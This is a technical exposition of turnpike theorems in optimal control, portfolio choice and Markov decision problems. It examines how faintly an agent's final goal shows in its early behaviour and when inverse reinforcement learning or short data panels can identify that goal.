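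The stock also has to be durable. If a fraction $\delta$ of it spoils each year, the stock changes by $u-\delta x$, where $u$ now stands for purchases. With no other holding cost, the signature becomes $\sinh\delta t/\sinh\delta T$. This is the formula from the one-resource example with $\delta$ in place of $\nu$, so spoilage hides a final aim in the same way as a running cost. The values below are for a 20-year plan with destinations one unit apart.

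| Spoilage per year | Difference in first purchases | Difference in stock halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.043 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.028 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.000045 | 0.0067 |
| 100% | 0.0000000041 | 0.000045 |

The rates are continuous, so a stock with a rate of 100% has 37% left after a year. The aim shows in durable machines almost as early as in gold, but stays hidden in food. If the agent also pays a holding cost, this combines with spoilage into a decay rate of $\sqrt{\nu^2+\delta^2}$, so a stock reveals the aim early only if its holding cost is low and it spoils slowly.

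Savings that earn interest at rate $g$ give the same signature in the stock as spoilage at that rate, but the largest deposits come first instead of last, because early deposits earn interest for longest. At 5% over twenty years, two savers whose targets are one unit apart differ by 0.043 in their first deposits and by 0.016 in their last.

These cases illustrate a formal condition in Grüne's survey. For linear dynamics, quadratic costs and no limits on the stocks, the standard property behind turnpike theorems (strict dissipativity) holds exactly when every pattern of stocks that doesn't affect the running cost dies out by itself. Spoiling food meets this condition because it dies out, but gold violates it because its level has an eigenvalue of exactly zero and doesn't affect the running cost. A limited vault wouldn't restore the property, since the condition for bounded stocks still excludes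 an eigenvalue of zero. In *Linear turnpike theorem*, Trélat (2020) proves a result for similar problems, in which some stocks move steadily in one direction while others settle, and the gap between the optimal path and the turnpike is linear instead of exponential.

More recent work on partial turnpikes also involves stocks with an eigenvalue of zero, but for a different reason. Sun and Yuan (2026), in *Partial Exponential Turnpike Phenomenon in Linear-Convex Optimal Control*, consider agents that can't influence some of their stocks at all. Whether a turnpike exists then depends on how those stocks behave on their own. Components that die out don't prevent a turnpike, but components that grow or oscillate do. If a component stays where it started, the agent spends the middle of the plan near the optimal steady state compatible with that starting level, so two agents with the same goal can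 settle at different levels because they started at different levels.

For example, suppose two farmers have identical aims and neither can buy or sell land. If the best herd is one animal per hectare, a farmer with 50 hectares keeps about 50 animals for most of the plan, and a farmer with 60 keeps about 60. The gold buyers, by contrast, can change their stock, and their costs don't depend on how much they hold. Sun and Yuan's running cost is strongly convex in all the stocks, and their agents have no terminal goal, so the theorem doesn't predict that such a goal would show early.

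It does make errors about the start more serious. The effect of misjudging the starting stock in the one-resource example fades as the agent approaches the turnpike, but the effect of misjudging the farmer's land never does. Someone who wrongly believes that both farmers have 50 hectares will attribute the ten extra animals to a different goal, and watching the herd for longer won't correct the mistake.

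### Stocks that take time to build

Huang and Song's theorem assumes that the agent's actions are not at their limits near the turnpike. Many real stocks have such limits. A shipyard, for example, can build only so many hulls a year. Suppose an agent needs 60 units of something that serves only its final goal, and can add at most 2 per period. It must start at least 30 periods before the end, and with any holding cost it starts no earlier than that. In a 100-period plan, it does nothing unusual until date 70 and then adds 2 units every period.

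That is much more warning than in the smooth example, where the signature reached 1% of its final size only 4.6 periods before the end. Small differences between goals also show up sooner. An agent that needs 61 units starts half a period before one that needs 60, and 30 periods before the end it is already the full unit ahead. Adding a quadratic penalty on acting (with $\nu=1$) makes the start less abrupt, but it comes at about the same time. The stock is only 0.013 units 34 periods before the end, reaches 2 units five periods later, and then grows at the maximum rate.

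The goal also shows early when purchases are irreversible and the agent wants to end below the turnpike. Suppose the turnpike is at 80 machines, the agent wants only 20 at the end, nobody will buy used machines, and they wear out at 5% per period. Even without replacements, the stock takes about 28 periods ($\ln 4/0.05$) to fall from 80 to 20. The agent therefore has to stop buying about 28 periods before the end, while one that wants to finish with 80 keeps replacing worn-out machines.

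These lead times depend on the size of the goal and the speed limit, not on the length of the plan, so on a long horizon the signature still comes late. The start moves to the beginning if the build-up takes as long as the whole plan, or if waiting is risky because rivals may take the stock first. For the second case, let $v$ be the value of one unit at the end, $h$ the cost of holding it for one period, and $p$ the chance per period that a rival takes a unit the agent hasn't bought. With $\tau$ periods left, buying now is worth $v-h\tau$ and waiting one period is worth $(1-p)(v-h(\tau-1))$. (The purchase price is the same at either date and is already subtracted from $v$.) The agent buys now if

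$$p\,\bigl(v-h(\tau-1)\bigr)>h.$$

Without rivals, $p$ is zero and the agent waits for as long as it can. If $p$ is 1% and 100 periods remain, the agent buys on the first day whenever a unit is worth more than the cost of storing it for 199 periods. If the unit is worth only 150 periods' storage, the agent waits until about 50 periods before the end. A modest threat can therefore bring the purchase forward to the first day if storage is cheap compared with the value of the goal.

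An observer can learn about the final aim from such early buying only if few other goals need the same stock. When there are rivals, everyone who needs fuel or land has a reason to buy it early, so a rush for fuel is weak evidence of what the fuel is for.

### Pace and patience

An observer might hope to learn more from how fast the agent moves. Pace depends on how much the agent discounts the future, which the one-resource example left out. Suppose the agent multiplies costs at date $t$ by $e^{-rt}$, where $r$ is its discount rate. The condition for the best path is then

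$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{-rt}\dot x\right)=\nu^2e^{-rt}x, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \ddot x-r\dot x-\nu^2x=0.$$

Trying $x=e^{st}$ gives $s^2-rs-\nu^2=0$, so

$$s=\frac r2\pm\sqrt{\frac{r^2}{4}+\nu^2}.$$

Without discounting, the two roots are $\nu$ and $-\nu$. With discounting, at $r=\nu=1$, they are 1.618 and $-0.618$. The negative root governs the approach to the turnpike, which slows from a rate of 1 to 0.618 because an impatient agent puts off the effort of reaching it. The positive root governs how fast the influence of the end fades going backward in time, and this rate rises from 1 to 1.618. With $T=20$, one unit of difference in destination changes the first action by $2\times10^{-14}$, compared with $4\times10^{-9}$ without discounting.

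Discounting thus makes aims harder to detect, but it clearly changes the agent's initial speed. If the agent starts 10 units above the turnpike, its initial speed is 10 without discounting and 6.18 with $r=1$. Even a discount rate of 0.05 lowers the speed to 9.75. That difference of 0.25 is about 60 million times the change caused by moving the destination one unit without discounting.

In Grüne's investment model, an investment of $x$ returns $5x^{0.34}$. Without Grüne's limits on investment, and with no end date, an investor who multiplies the value of each later period by a further factor $\beta$ always reinvests a share $0.34\beta$ of the return. From the first period, that share is 34% as $\beta$ approaches 1 and 32.3% for $\beta=0.95$. Investment settles at 2.23 in the first case and 2.07 in the second, so in this model patience changes the turnpike as well as the share reinvested.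 If an undiscounted investor with a ten-period plan also receives a terminal payoff equal to the logarithm of the final investment, the first reinvested share rises by 0.003 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for the change in patience.

However, an observer can't reliably infer an agent's patience from its pace of approach alone. In the quadratic example, an agent with $r=1$ and $\nu=1$ approaches the turnpike exactly as an undiscounted agent with $\nu=0.618$ does. An observer could tell them apart only in the closing phase, when the first leaves at a rate of 1.618 and the second at 0.618. Pace also gives no evidence when an agent starts on the turnpike, because there is no approach to observe.

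Discounting also makes an agent's resting point weaker evidence of its goal. *Local turnpike analysis using local dissipativity for discrete time discounted optimal control* (2021) explains that several stable resting points are much more likely to coexist when the future is discounted. In undiscounted problems where the agent can steer freely, two can coexist on arbitrarily long horizons only if they cost the same. Suppose one resting point costs 1 more per period than another, and moving between them costs 15. An undiscounted agent with a long plan moves, since it recovers the cost in 15 periods. At a discount rate of 10%, all the future savings are worth only 10 today, less than the cost of moving, so an agent that starts at the worse point stays there. An observer who sees two agents resting at different points therefore can't conclude that they have different goals.

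### Choices that coincide exactly

In the smooth examples, an agent adjusts its action slightly when prices change slightly. An agent that picks from a short list of actions can't do that, so it picks the same action as long as the influence of the end is too weak to change the ranking of its options.

Shapiro (1968), in *Turnpike Planning Horizons for a Markovian Decision Model*, proved that in problems with finitely many states and actions and discounted future rewards, if the horizon is long enough, the best immediate decision is one of those that would be best with an infinite horizon. Shapiro also gave an upper bound on how long is enough. Piunovskiy (2021), in *Turnpikes and Random Walk*, restates the proof. The proof starts from the terminal reward and works out the value of each state with one period to go, then two, and so on. Each step multiplies the largest distance from the infinite-horizon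 values by at most the discount factor $\beta$. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest loss that any wrong action causes in the infinite-horizon problem. Once the distance is below $\Delta/2$, the terminal reward can no longer make a wrong action look best.

With $\beta=0.9$, a smallest loss of 1, and terminal rewards within 100 of the infinite-horizon values, the distance falls below one half when $100\times0.9^k<0.5$, which first happens at $k=51$. In a plan of 200 periods, all agents with such rewards follow the same rule for the first 149. If the environment involves chance, they also take the same actions whenever they meet the same events. Making the final stakes ten times as large adds only 22 periods to the 51.

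The result requires a unique best action in every state. Piunovskiy notes that if two actions tie, one of them can fail to be optimal at the first step however long the horizon is, so the terminal reward can still determine the choice. Suppose a trader can settle in a northern or a southern port, both earn 1 per period, and moving between them costs 3. A trader who wants to finish in the north goes north on the first day, and one who wants to finish in the south goes south, so their goals are visible at once on any horizon. If the southern port earns 1.01 instead, the trader who wants to finish in the north gains 0.01 per period by going south first but pays 3 to move at the end. On horizons above 300 periods, both traders therefore start in the south. On shorter ones, they still separate immediately.

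Near-ties can therefore make the required horizon very long. In the example with $\beta=0.9$, reducing the smallest loss from 1 to 0.001 raises the guaranteed figure from 51 periods to 116. *Uniform Turnpike Theorems for Finite Markov Decision Processes* shows that the required horizon is finite for any fixed discount factor, but that for all except some special decision problems it grows without limit as the discount factor approaches certain values. An observer who knows the discount factor only roughly may be unable to say how long the early choices will stay the same.

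Piunovskiy also proves a version without discounting. If the value of an extra period becomes the same in every state as the horizon grows, the early decisions must be among the best for the long-run average. A built-in cycle can keep this condition from holding. For example, an agent that must switch between two rooms every period and wants to end in the red one must choose the right room at its first step.

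Exact agreement can also occur when stocks vary continuously. In the fishery, suppose one planner gets nothing for fish left at the end and another gets 0.5 per unit of density. At 0.23 time units before the end, the first planner switches to the maximum fishing rate. The second does so at 0.17 time units before the end. Until the first planner switches, both have exactly the same stock and fishing rate. The running cost is linear in the fishing rate, so at the turnpike price every rate is equally good at the margin, and a planner can stay exactly at the turnpike and then leave it abruptly.

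Penalties with a kink produce the same effect. In *The Finite-Time Turnpike Phenomenon for Optimal Control Problems*, Gugat, Schuster and Zuazua (2020) study agents penalised in proportion to their distance from a desired state instead of its square. In their first example, the agent starts one unit below the desired state, and the weight on distance is $\gamma$. It arrives exactly at date 1 if $\gamma=1$ and at about date 0.77 if $\gamma=2$, and stays there for the rest of any sufficiently long plan. Their more general theorems require that the agent can steer the system exactly to any state within a fixed time. One theorem penalises the largest deviation after that time and requires a large enough weight. Another uses a penalty that becomes infinitely steep at the prescribed arrival time, and holds for any positive weight.

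The problems in those theorems have no final aim, except where Gugat and colleagues prescribe an end state, which is the turnpike itself. The one-resource example can show what happens with other destinations if we replace its running cost with $|x|+u^2$. Both agents start at 10, with A heading for 5 and B for 6. Away from the turnpike, the best path satisfies $\ddot x=\tfrac12$, so it is a parabola that touches zero with zero speed. Both agents reach the turnpike at date 6.3. An agent heading for $x_1$ leaves it $2\sqrt{x_1}$ before the end. With $T=20$, A leaves at date 15.5 and B at date 15.1.

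The two paths are therefore identical for the first 15.1 periods, whereas under the squared cost they already differed by 5 billionths at date 1. Under a squared cost, a small first step off the turnpike adds almost nothing to the total cost, so the agent takes it very early. Under $|x|$, the cost of even the smallest departure is proportional to its size and accumulates for as long as it lasts, so the cost of leaving early exceeds the benefit.

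Turnpikes in smooth problems are usually not exact. Faulwasser and Grüne report that a turnpike away from the limits is never exact if the linearized dynamics are controllable and the steady-state problem is smooth and regular. (The fishery is an exception because its prices don't determine the fishing rate.) Where these conditions hold, a sufficiently precise instrument could in principle detect the goal on the first day. No instrument could do so in the kinked example or in Shapiro's decision problems, because agents with different goals behave the same way early on.

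## Long-horizon investors: aims in the make-up of a portfolio

In the examples so far, the agent usually brings its stock to a fixed level and keeps it there until the closing phase. An investor's wealth keeps growing instead, but over a long horizon the make-up of the portfolio settles down, meaning the split of wealth between risky assets, such as shares, and safe ones. This case suits the observer's problem well because the aim is a payoff at a distant date, the holdings are visible, and the optimal portfolio can often be computed exactly.

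### The theorem and the role of growth

A utility function $U(W)$ measures how much an investor values ending with wealth $W$, and its slope $U'(W)$ is the value of one more unit. Under a power utility the slope is $W^{-R}$, where $R$ is the investor's relative risk aversion. In the standard model, which the economist Robert Merton introduced, an investor with a power utility always keeps the same share of wealth in the risky asset:

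$$m=\frac{\mu-r}{R\,\sigma^2}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the risky asset's average return, $r$ is the safe interest rate and $\sigma$ is the volatility of the risky return. If shares return 4 percentage points more than the safe asset and have a volatility of 20%, the Merton share is 50% for $R=2$ and 25% for $R=4$. Investors with these two values of $R$ hold different portfolios at every horizon.

The turnpike theorem is about investors who differ in other ways. Let $\pi(\tau,W)$ be the best risky share for an investor with wealth $W$ and time to go $\tau$. If the interest rate is positive and

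$$\frac{U'(W)}{W^{-R}}\to 1 \ \text{ as } W\to\infty, \qquad\text{then}\qquad \pi(\tau,W)\to m \ \text{ as } \tau\to\infty.$$

So two investors who value extra money alike when very rich choose nearly the same portfolio on a long horizon, even if they value it differently when poor. *Abstract, Classic, and Explicit Turnpikes* (Guasoni, Kardaras and colleagues, 2011) extends the theorem to markets in which returns depend on the past and investors can't insure against every risk. The extension keeps the condition on $U'$ and requires the safe asset to grow without bound.

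*Turnpike Property and Convergence Rate for an Investment Model with General Utility* (Bian and Zheng, 2014) quotes John Cox and Chi-fu Huang's 1992 explanation of why growth matters. With positive interest, any payoff with an upper limit costs almost nothing today if it is due far enough in the future. The investor can therefore secure all the modest outcomes with a small part of present wealth and spend the rest on very large ones, so only the attitude to great wealth affects the portfolio. For a long time, proofs of the turnpike result also assumed that returns in different periods are independent. *Portfolio Turnpikes* (Dybvig, Rogers and Back, 1999) showed that the result doesn't need this assumption and depends only on the discounting of future payments.

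The condition at high wealth excludes some natural goals. Bian and Zheng solve the problem of an investor who has no use for more than a fixed amount $H$. Suppose $H$ is 200, and the investor has 100 and can earn 3% safely. The safe asset doubles in 23 years, so with more time than that the investor holds no shares. With ten years left, their formula gives a portfolio with 84% in shares if the volatility is 20%. This goal is easy to tell from any power utility on a long horizon, because its portfolio approaches a different limit.

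### A fixed sum due at the end

How fast the portfolios come together is easiest to see in an example with an exact answer, worked out here from the standard model. An investor with risk aversion $R$ must hand over a sum $F$ at date $T$ and cares about what is left. The investor can make sure of the payment by putting $Fe^{-r(T-t)}$ into the safe asset, where it grows to exactly $F$. The rest of the wealth is then free, and the investor treats it as an ordinary Merton investor would. As a share of total wealth $W$, the risky holding is

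$$\pi = m\left(1-\frac{F\,e^{-r(T-t)}}{W}\right).$$

An investor with the same wealth and risk aversion but no payment to make holds $m$. The goal signature in the portfolio is therefore today's cost of the final payment as a fraction of present wealth. The table shows how far the risky share falls below the Merton share when $F$ is half of present wealth.

| Interest rate | 10 years to go | 50 years to go | 100 years to go |
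|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 45% | 30% | 18% |
| 3% | 37% | 11% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 30% | 4.1% | 0.3% |

Without interest the signature never shrinks, so the theorem requires growth. At 3% interest, the signature halves for every 23 years added to the horizon. In the one-resource control example, with a decay rate of 1, it halved for every 0.7 units of time. Shrinking the signature by a factor of $e^{-20}$ takes 667 years at 3% interest, compared with 20 units of time in the control example.

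The control agent's rate came from the penalty for being away from the turnpike, whereas the investor's comes from the interest rate, which is a few per cent a year. The investor incurs no such penalty for holding a safe reserve and sets it aside on the first day. The reserve is small only because it has a long time to earn interest.

This signature need not grow as the deadline approaches, because the reserve grows at the interest rate while the rest of the portfolio usually grows faster. For the investor with $R=2$, 50 years to go and the 4-point premium on shares, the risky share starts 11% below the Merton share and, if market returns are middling, ends only about 6% below it. An observer who missed the aim at the start may therefore find it harder to see later. For investors whose benchmark is logarithmic utility ($R=1$), Guasoni and colleagues prove that on long horizons the ratio of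 the two wealths very probably stays near 1 throughout the plan, including its last day, so there may be no late divergence to observe.

### How fast other aims fade

A fixed payment is a simple difference between goals, since it has the same size however rich the investor becomes. Other differences grow with wealth, and these fade more slowly. Yamamichi (2025), in *Convergence Rates of Turnpike Theorems for Portfolio Choice in Stochastic Factor Models*, gives a rate that covers both kinds, for risk aversion of 1 or more. Let $I(z)$ be the final wealth at which one more unit is worth $z$ to the investor. For a power utility it is $z^{-1/R}$. Suppose that the other investor's $I(z)$ differs from this by at most a constant times $1+z^{-a}$, with $a$ at least 0 and below $1/R$. The two portfolios then differ by at most a constant times

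$$P(T)^{\,1-aR},$$

where $P(T)$ is today's price of a bond that pays 1 at date $T$ and nothing before. The constant depends on present wealth and market conditions but not on the horizon. A fixed sum corresponds to $a=0$, which gives the bond price itself, as in the example. (The theorem strictly requires a utility defined for all positive wealth, whereas the investor who owes $F$ can't end with less than $F$.) The bond price normally falls exponentially with $T$, but Yamamichi's formula also works when interest rates vary.

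With a constant interest rate, the formula agrees with the one Bian and Zheng proved in 2014, the first explicit rate for a portfolio turnpike. These formulas give guaranteed minimum rates, and actual convergence can be much faster. Bian and Zheng solved one case exactly, for an investor whose risk aversion falls from 1/2 to 1/4 as wealth rises. The general theorem guarantees a rate of $r/2$, but the true rate is $r/2+2\theta^2$, where $\theta$ is the Sharpe ratio, the extra return on shares divided by their volatility. With $r=3\%$ and $\theta=0.2$, the guaranteed rate is 1.5% a year and the true rate is 9.5%. This investor's risk aversion is low enough that they borrow heavily to buy shares, so their expected wealth grows much faster than the interest rate.

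In a target-date fund, many people with the same retirement date pool their savings under one manager. Guasoni and colleagues consider a manager who maximises a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, with each member receiving a fixed proportion of the proceeds. If the horizon is long enough, the manager invests as the least risk-averse member would, whatever the weights. An observer of the early portfolio therefore couldn't tell which member's welfare the manager weights most.

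Retirement may come too soon for this to happen. Suppose the members have risk aversions of 2 and 2.5. Yamamichi's result for fixed proportions guarantees a rate of just under half the interest rate, or about 1.5% a year when $r$ is 3%. If the manager can instead divide the proceeds to maximize the weighted sum, the guarantee drops to 0.6%. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.2, calculating the leading terms directly gives 1.6% and 0.7%, close to the guarantees. The more cautious member's influence halves for roughly every 43 years added to the horizon if the proportions are fixed, and every 102 years if the manager chooses the division. Over a working life of 40 years, the weights can therefore still visibly affect the first portfolio. Dybvig and colleagues similarly criticized their own subject because convergence often takes too long to be relevant.

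### Investors who also spend along the way

Most people spend some of their wealth before the end. Bian and Zheng (2018), in *Turnpike Property and Convergence Rate for an Investment and Consumption Model*, add a running payoff from consumption to the payoff from final wealth, each with its own risk aversion. The table gives the risky asset as a multiple of wealth in three of their cases, at an interest rate of 2%. An investor who cared only about consumption would hold the multiple in the bottom row at every date, so the difference from that row is the signature of the final aim. (Multiples above 1 mean that the investor borrows to buy shares.)

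| Years to go | Final wealth 2/3, consumption 1/3 | Final wealth 1/3, consumption 2/3 | Final wealth 2/3, consumption 4/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.61 | 2.61 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 2.90 | 1.75 | 1.27 |
| 25 | 2.97 | 1.67 | 1.26 |
| 50 | 2.99 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| No final aim | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.25 |

The column headings give the two risk aversions. In the first and third columns, the final aim's effect on the holding fades at a moderate pace with distance from the end. Ten years before the end, the aim changes the holding by 3% in the first column and 2% in the third. At 100 years, it changes the holding by less than 0.1% in both.

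In the middle column, by contrast, the effect of the final aim first shrinks as the horizon lengthens, then grows until the final aim determines the whole portfolio. The holding slowly approaches 3, which is what someone who cares only about final wealth would hold. It is still 17% short with 100 years to go and 0.7% short with 200. The signature is smallest at around 25 years, so an observer would find the final aim harder to see in a 25-year plan than in a 100-year one.

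The reason is again growth. An investor's wealth isn't bounded, so someone with low enough risk aversion over final wealth gains so much from letting it grow that, on a long horizon, they consume almost nothing early on. In the fishery, a reward for fish left at the end couldn't move the steady state because the fish density stayed bounded. With these numbers, final wealth dominates when risk aversion over it is below 1/2 and also below risk aversion over consumption. Otherwise, risk aversion over consumption determines the limit. All the investors in the table have unusually low risk aversion, below 1, so the multiples are a poor guide to what ordinary savers hold.

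Bian and Zheng also compute a case in which the portfolio never reaches the Merton share. The investor's utility from consumption resembles a power utility only when consumption is high. With 100 years to go and interest at 2%, the risky multiple is 0.69 for an investor with a wealth of 1, 0.82 with a wealth of 10 and 1.07 with a wealth of 100, while the Merton multiple is 1.33. The investor has to decide how much to spend today, when spending may be low, so the attitude to low spending affects the portfolio from the start, even when there is a long time for wealth to grow.

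### Which assets reveal what

The choice of resources, one of the three places to look for a signature, is a limited one in these models. Bian and Zheng point out that their results carry over to a market with many risky assets, where the amount held in each is a number fixed by the market times a factor that depends on the investor and is the same for every asset. All investors therefore hold the risky assets in the same proportions. An investor's goal changes only the split between this common bundle and the safe asset, much as the distant goals in Huang and Song's two-stock problem changed only the amount of one mixture.

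When interest rates and expected returns vary, the mix itself can differ. Investors then add what Yamamichi calls excess hedging demands, holdings that protect them against changes in future investment conditions and whose size depends on the investor's goal. But for a class of models with varying interest rates, Yamamichi proves that as the horizon lengthens, the difference between two investors' hedging demands fades at the same rate as the difference in the rest of their portfolios. The hedges therefore give an observer a second measurement of the aim, but a longer horizon weakens it as quickly as the first.

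The fixed-sum example suggests that a final aim would be easier to see early on if the investor had to deliver an asset that pays little income, because the reserve for it shrinks with the horizon at the rate of that income. Suppose the investor owes 1,000 ounces of gold at date $T$ instead of a sum of money, and can store gold for free. Gold pays no interest, so being sure of 1,000 ounces at the end costs the price of 1,000 ounces today, whether the end is 10 years away or 100. The investor holds that gold from the first day, on top of what a Merton investor would hold with the remaining wealth, so the signature doesn't shrink with the horizon. If the investor instead owes a house that earns 4% a year in rent, which can be reinvested in housing, the reserve is $e^{-0.04(T-t)}$ of a house, or 14% of one when the debt is due in 50 years.

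For the same reason, it may be impossible to tell from a portfolio what the money is for. Two savers who each need the same sum in 2060, one for a hospital and the other for a yacht, hold the same assets if the two prices are fixed in money. Neither has to buy anything specific before the end, because money can be exchanged for either at once. A planner who must build docks or operating theatres over many years has to commit to one or the other before the end.

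Even the amount can be hard to read from a single portfolio. With 50 years to go and interest at 3%, an investor with $R=2$ who owes half of present wealth holds 44.4% in shares, and so does an investor with $R=2.25$ who owes nothing. Their portfolios differ once their wealth changes. If both suddenly became twice as rich, the first would raise the share to 47.2% and the second would keep it at 44.4%. Such patterns over time make it possible to learn about preferences from behaviour. Dybvig and Rogers (1997), in *Recovery of Preferences from Observed Wealth in a Single Realization*, show that one path of wealth is enough to infer preferences over the final payoff if the market is complete and the observer knows the probability law of returns. In their numerical tests, even five years of noisy monthly observations of a portfolio gave useful information.

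The assumption that the observer knows that law is a strong one. The models describe one investor who is too small to move prices, trades without cost, agrees with the observer about the market and has no reason to hide their aims. A different view of the market can by itself lead to the same portfolio as a different goal. An investor with $R=2$ and no debt would also hold 44.4% in shares if they expected shares to beat the safe asset by 3.55 percentage points a year instead of 4. At a volatility of 20%, a century of returns still leaves a standard error of 2 points in the estimate of that premium, so two reasonable investors could easily differ by more than the 0.45 points that would account for the whole signature.

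## Whether a perfectly observed early path determines the goal

Even if an observer records every early stock and action without error, some goals may be impossible to tell apart because they make exactly the same behaviour optimal. When goals lead to different behaviour, perfect data would in principle reveal the goal, however small the difference.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning studies how to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Rudolf Kalman asked an early version of this question in 1964: whether an observer could work out the coefficients of a quadratic cost from the optimal policy. If the agent always takes the best action, its behaviour reveals little about its reward. A reward that is the same everywhere makes every action optimal, so it fits anything the agent does.

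Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, get a more exact answer by studying an agent that randomises slightly. It takes every action sometimes, but takes worse ones less often. The observer knows how the environment works and how often the agent takes each action in each state. The rewards that fit this behaviour are

$$r(s,a)=k\log p(a\mid s)+V(s)-g\,E[V(s')]$$

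for any function $V$ whatever. Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $p(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes it. The number $k$ sets how much the agent randomises (as $k$ approaches zero, it always takes the best action), and $g$ is the factor by which it discounts the next period. $V(s)$ is the total value the agent expects from state $s$ onwards, and $E[V(s')]$ is the average value of the state $s'$ that follows.

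The formula comes from the agent's choice rule. Taking $a$ in $s$ is worth $r(s,a)+g\,E[V(s')]$ in total, and the agent takes it with probability

$$p(a\mid s)=\exp\left(\frac{r(s,a)+g\,E[V(s')]-V(s)}{k}\right).$$

Taking logarithms and solving for $r$ gives the result. Behaviour shows how good an action is overall, but not how much of that comes from the immediate reward rather than from what follows. With $n$ states and $m$ actions, a reward consists of $nm$ numbers. The action probabilities give only $n(m-1)$ of these, because they sum to 1 in each state. The missing $n$ numbers are the values $V(s)$.

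Suppose two travellers, Anna and Ben, book each evening whether to spend the next day in town or at the coast. Both book the coast 80% of the time, wherever they are. We set $k=1$ and $g=0.9$. If $V$ is zero in both places, the formula gives a reward of $\log 0.8=-0.22$ for booking the coast and $\log 0.2=-1.61$ for booking the town. Adding a constant to every reward changes no decision, so we can add 1.61 to both to get Anna's reward. She earns 1.39 for booking the coast and 0 for booking the town, wherever she is when she books.

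If $V$ is 1.54 at the coast and 0 in town, the formula, with the same constant added, gives 1.54 for each day at the coast and 0 for each day in town, whatever the traveller books next. This is the reward for Ben, who gets no bonus but enjoys the coast. He discounts tomorrow by 0.9, so a day at the coast is worth 1.39 to him when he books it. Someone who dislikes the coast could behave the same way, because a bonus of 10.39 per booking and a loss of 10 per day at the coast also lead to 80%.

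Cao and colleagues tested whether an exact policy is enough to recover the reward behind it, using a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions. They searched from six random starting points for a reward that explained the policy. The rewards they found reproduced the policy almost perfectly but didn't match the true reward.

An observer who knows the form of the reward can identify the goal. If the observer knows that the reward depends only on where the traveller is, only Ben's reward fits. But a wrong assumption about the form gives the wrong goal. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning in effect take $V$ to be constant, which treats the agent as if it cared only about immediate rewards. Such a method would assign Anna's goal to Ben. For a planner who builds steelworks in order to have ships later, it would identify steelworks as the goal.

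### When the data stop before the plan ends

In a plan with a final date $T$, the value of a state also depends on the date, and at the end it equals the terminal payoff, $V_T=S$. Suppose the observer already knows the running reward and wants to find $S$, but the data stop at an earlier date $\tau$. Comparing two actions $a$ and $b$ at that date gives

$$k\log\frac{p_\tau(a\mid s)}{p_\tau(b\mid s)}=r(s,a)-r(s,b)+g\Bigl(E[V_{\tau+1}\mid s,a]-E[V_{\tau+1}\mid s,b]\Bigr).$$

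The terminal payoff affects this comparison only through $V_{\tau+1}$, the value of continuing. The observer can therefore recover at most that value, up to a constant, for the states the agent could reach next. If two terminal payoffs lead to the same $V_{\tau+1}$, the observer cannot tell them apart from the data.

This can easily happen with the travellers. Because they can book either place from wherever they are, a prize for being at the coast on the last day affects only their last booking, so records that stop one evening earlier contain no trace of the prize.

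Economists face the same difficulty in dynamic discrete choice models, which they use to study decisions such as when a firm leaves a market or when a bus company replaces an engine. Their data often cover only a few years of a much longer plan. *Identifying dynamic discrete choice models off short panels* (Arcidiacono and Miller, 2020) shows that such data don't identify the payoffs when the agent's horizon extends past the end of the data. They still identify how the agent would respond to a temporary change in payoffs, but generally not how it would respond to a change in the way actions lead to new states.

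In an earlier draft under the same title, Arcidiacono and Miller (2013) assume that the observer knows the discount factor and the distribution of the random influences on choice, and they set the payoff of one action to zero. Under these assumptions, data covering the whole plan would determine all the other payoffs. When the data stop early, each payoff also depends on the unknown value of continuing after the last observation. The number of missing quantities is at most one less than the number of states the agent could be in just after the data end.

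Anna and Ben show why a temporary change in payoffs is easier to predict. If booking the coast carries a tax of 1 for one evening, its total advantage falls from 1.39 to 0.39 for both of them, and both book it about 60% of the time. An observer can predict this without knowing where the 1.39 came from. But if half of all coast bookings will fall through for one evening and leave the traveller in town, Anna still gets her bonus and books the coast 80% of the time, while Ben books it only 67%.

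Arcidiacono and Miller's draft also describes an exception. Whatever a bus company does this month, replacing the engine next month leaves it with a new engine. An observer can therefore compare this month's options by assuming a replacement follows each one, so that the unknown later values cancel. This can identify the payoffs up to shortly before the data end, if the observer fixes the payoff of replacement. It doesn't help to find a final aim, because the comparison excludes everything after the replacement.

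A single path contains less information than a full set of choice probabilities, since it shows only what the agent did in the states it visited. In the one-resource example from the theory of exponential turnpikes, take $\nu=1$, $T=20$ and a start on the turnpike, and compare these goals:

- The agent must end one unit above the turnpike.
- The agent earns 2 for each unit it holds at the end.
- The agent wants to end two units above the turnpike and pays the square of any shortfall.

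All of them produce the same path, which ends at one unit. (The numbers needed for an exact match differ from 2 only around the seventeenth decimal place.) An observer who knew the first action exactly could calculate the whole path and the value of a little more stock at its end. But the observer would not learn the value of ending anywhere else, even by watching until the last day.

### Hidden goals and faint goals

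*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) puts goals in the same behaviour class if they lead to the same choices after every history that can occur. A goal can affect events only through the agent's behaviour, so an observer can learn at most which class the goal belongs to. A hundred equally likely goals represent 6.6 bits of uncertainty, but if they fall into only two behaviour classes, watching the agent reveals at most 1 bit.

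An observer may not have even that much, because different behaviours can have outcomes that look alike. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measured both effects in 50,000 random one-step problems with five goals and eight actions. Of the 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal, outcomes revealed 0.50 on average. Another 1.69 bits stayed hidden because outcomes were random, and only 0.14 because different goals led to identical behaviour.

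Long plans can differ greatly from these random problems because the classes depend on how long the observer watches. Under Shapiro's theorem and in the example with a kinked cost, different goals form one class until their paths separate. In the smooth one-resource example, every destination has its own class from the first action, so by this measure that action fully reveals the goal, however faint its signature.

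When a goal's signature is faint, better measurement or waiting would help an observer identify the goal. If two goals produce exactly the same early path, no measurement of that path can distinguish them, and waiting helps only if the paths separate later. Near a turnpike, the signature is usually faint rather than absent, at least where costs are smooth, stocks vary continuously and actions aren't at their limits.

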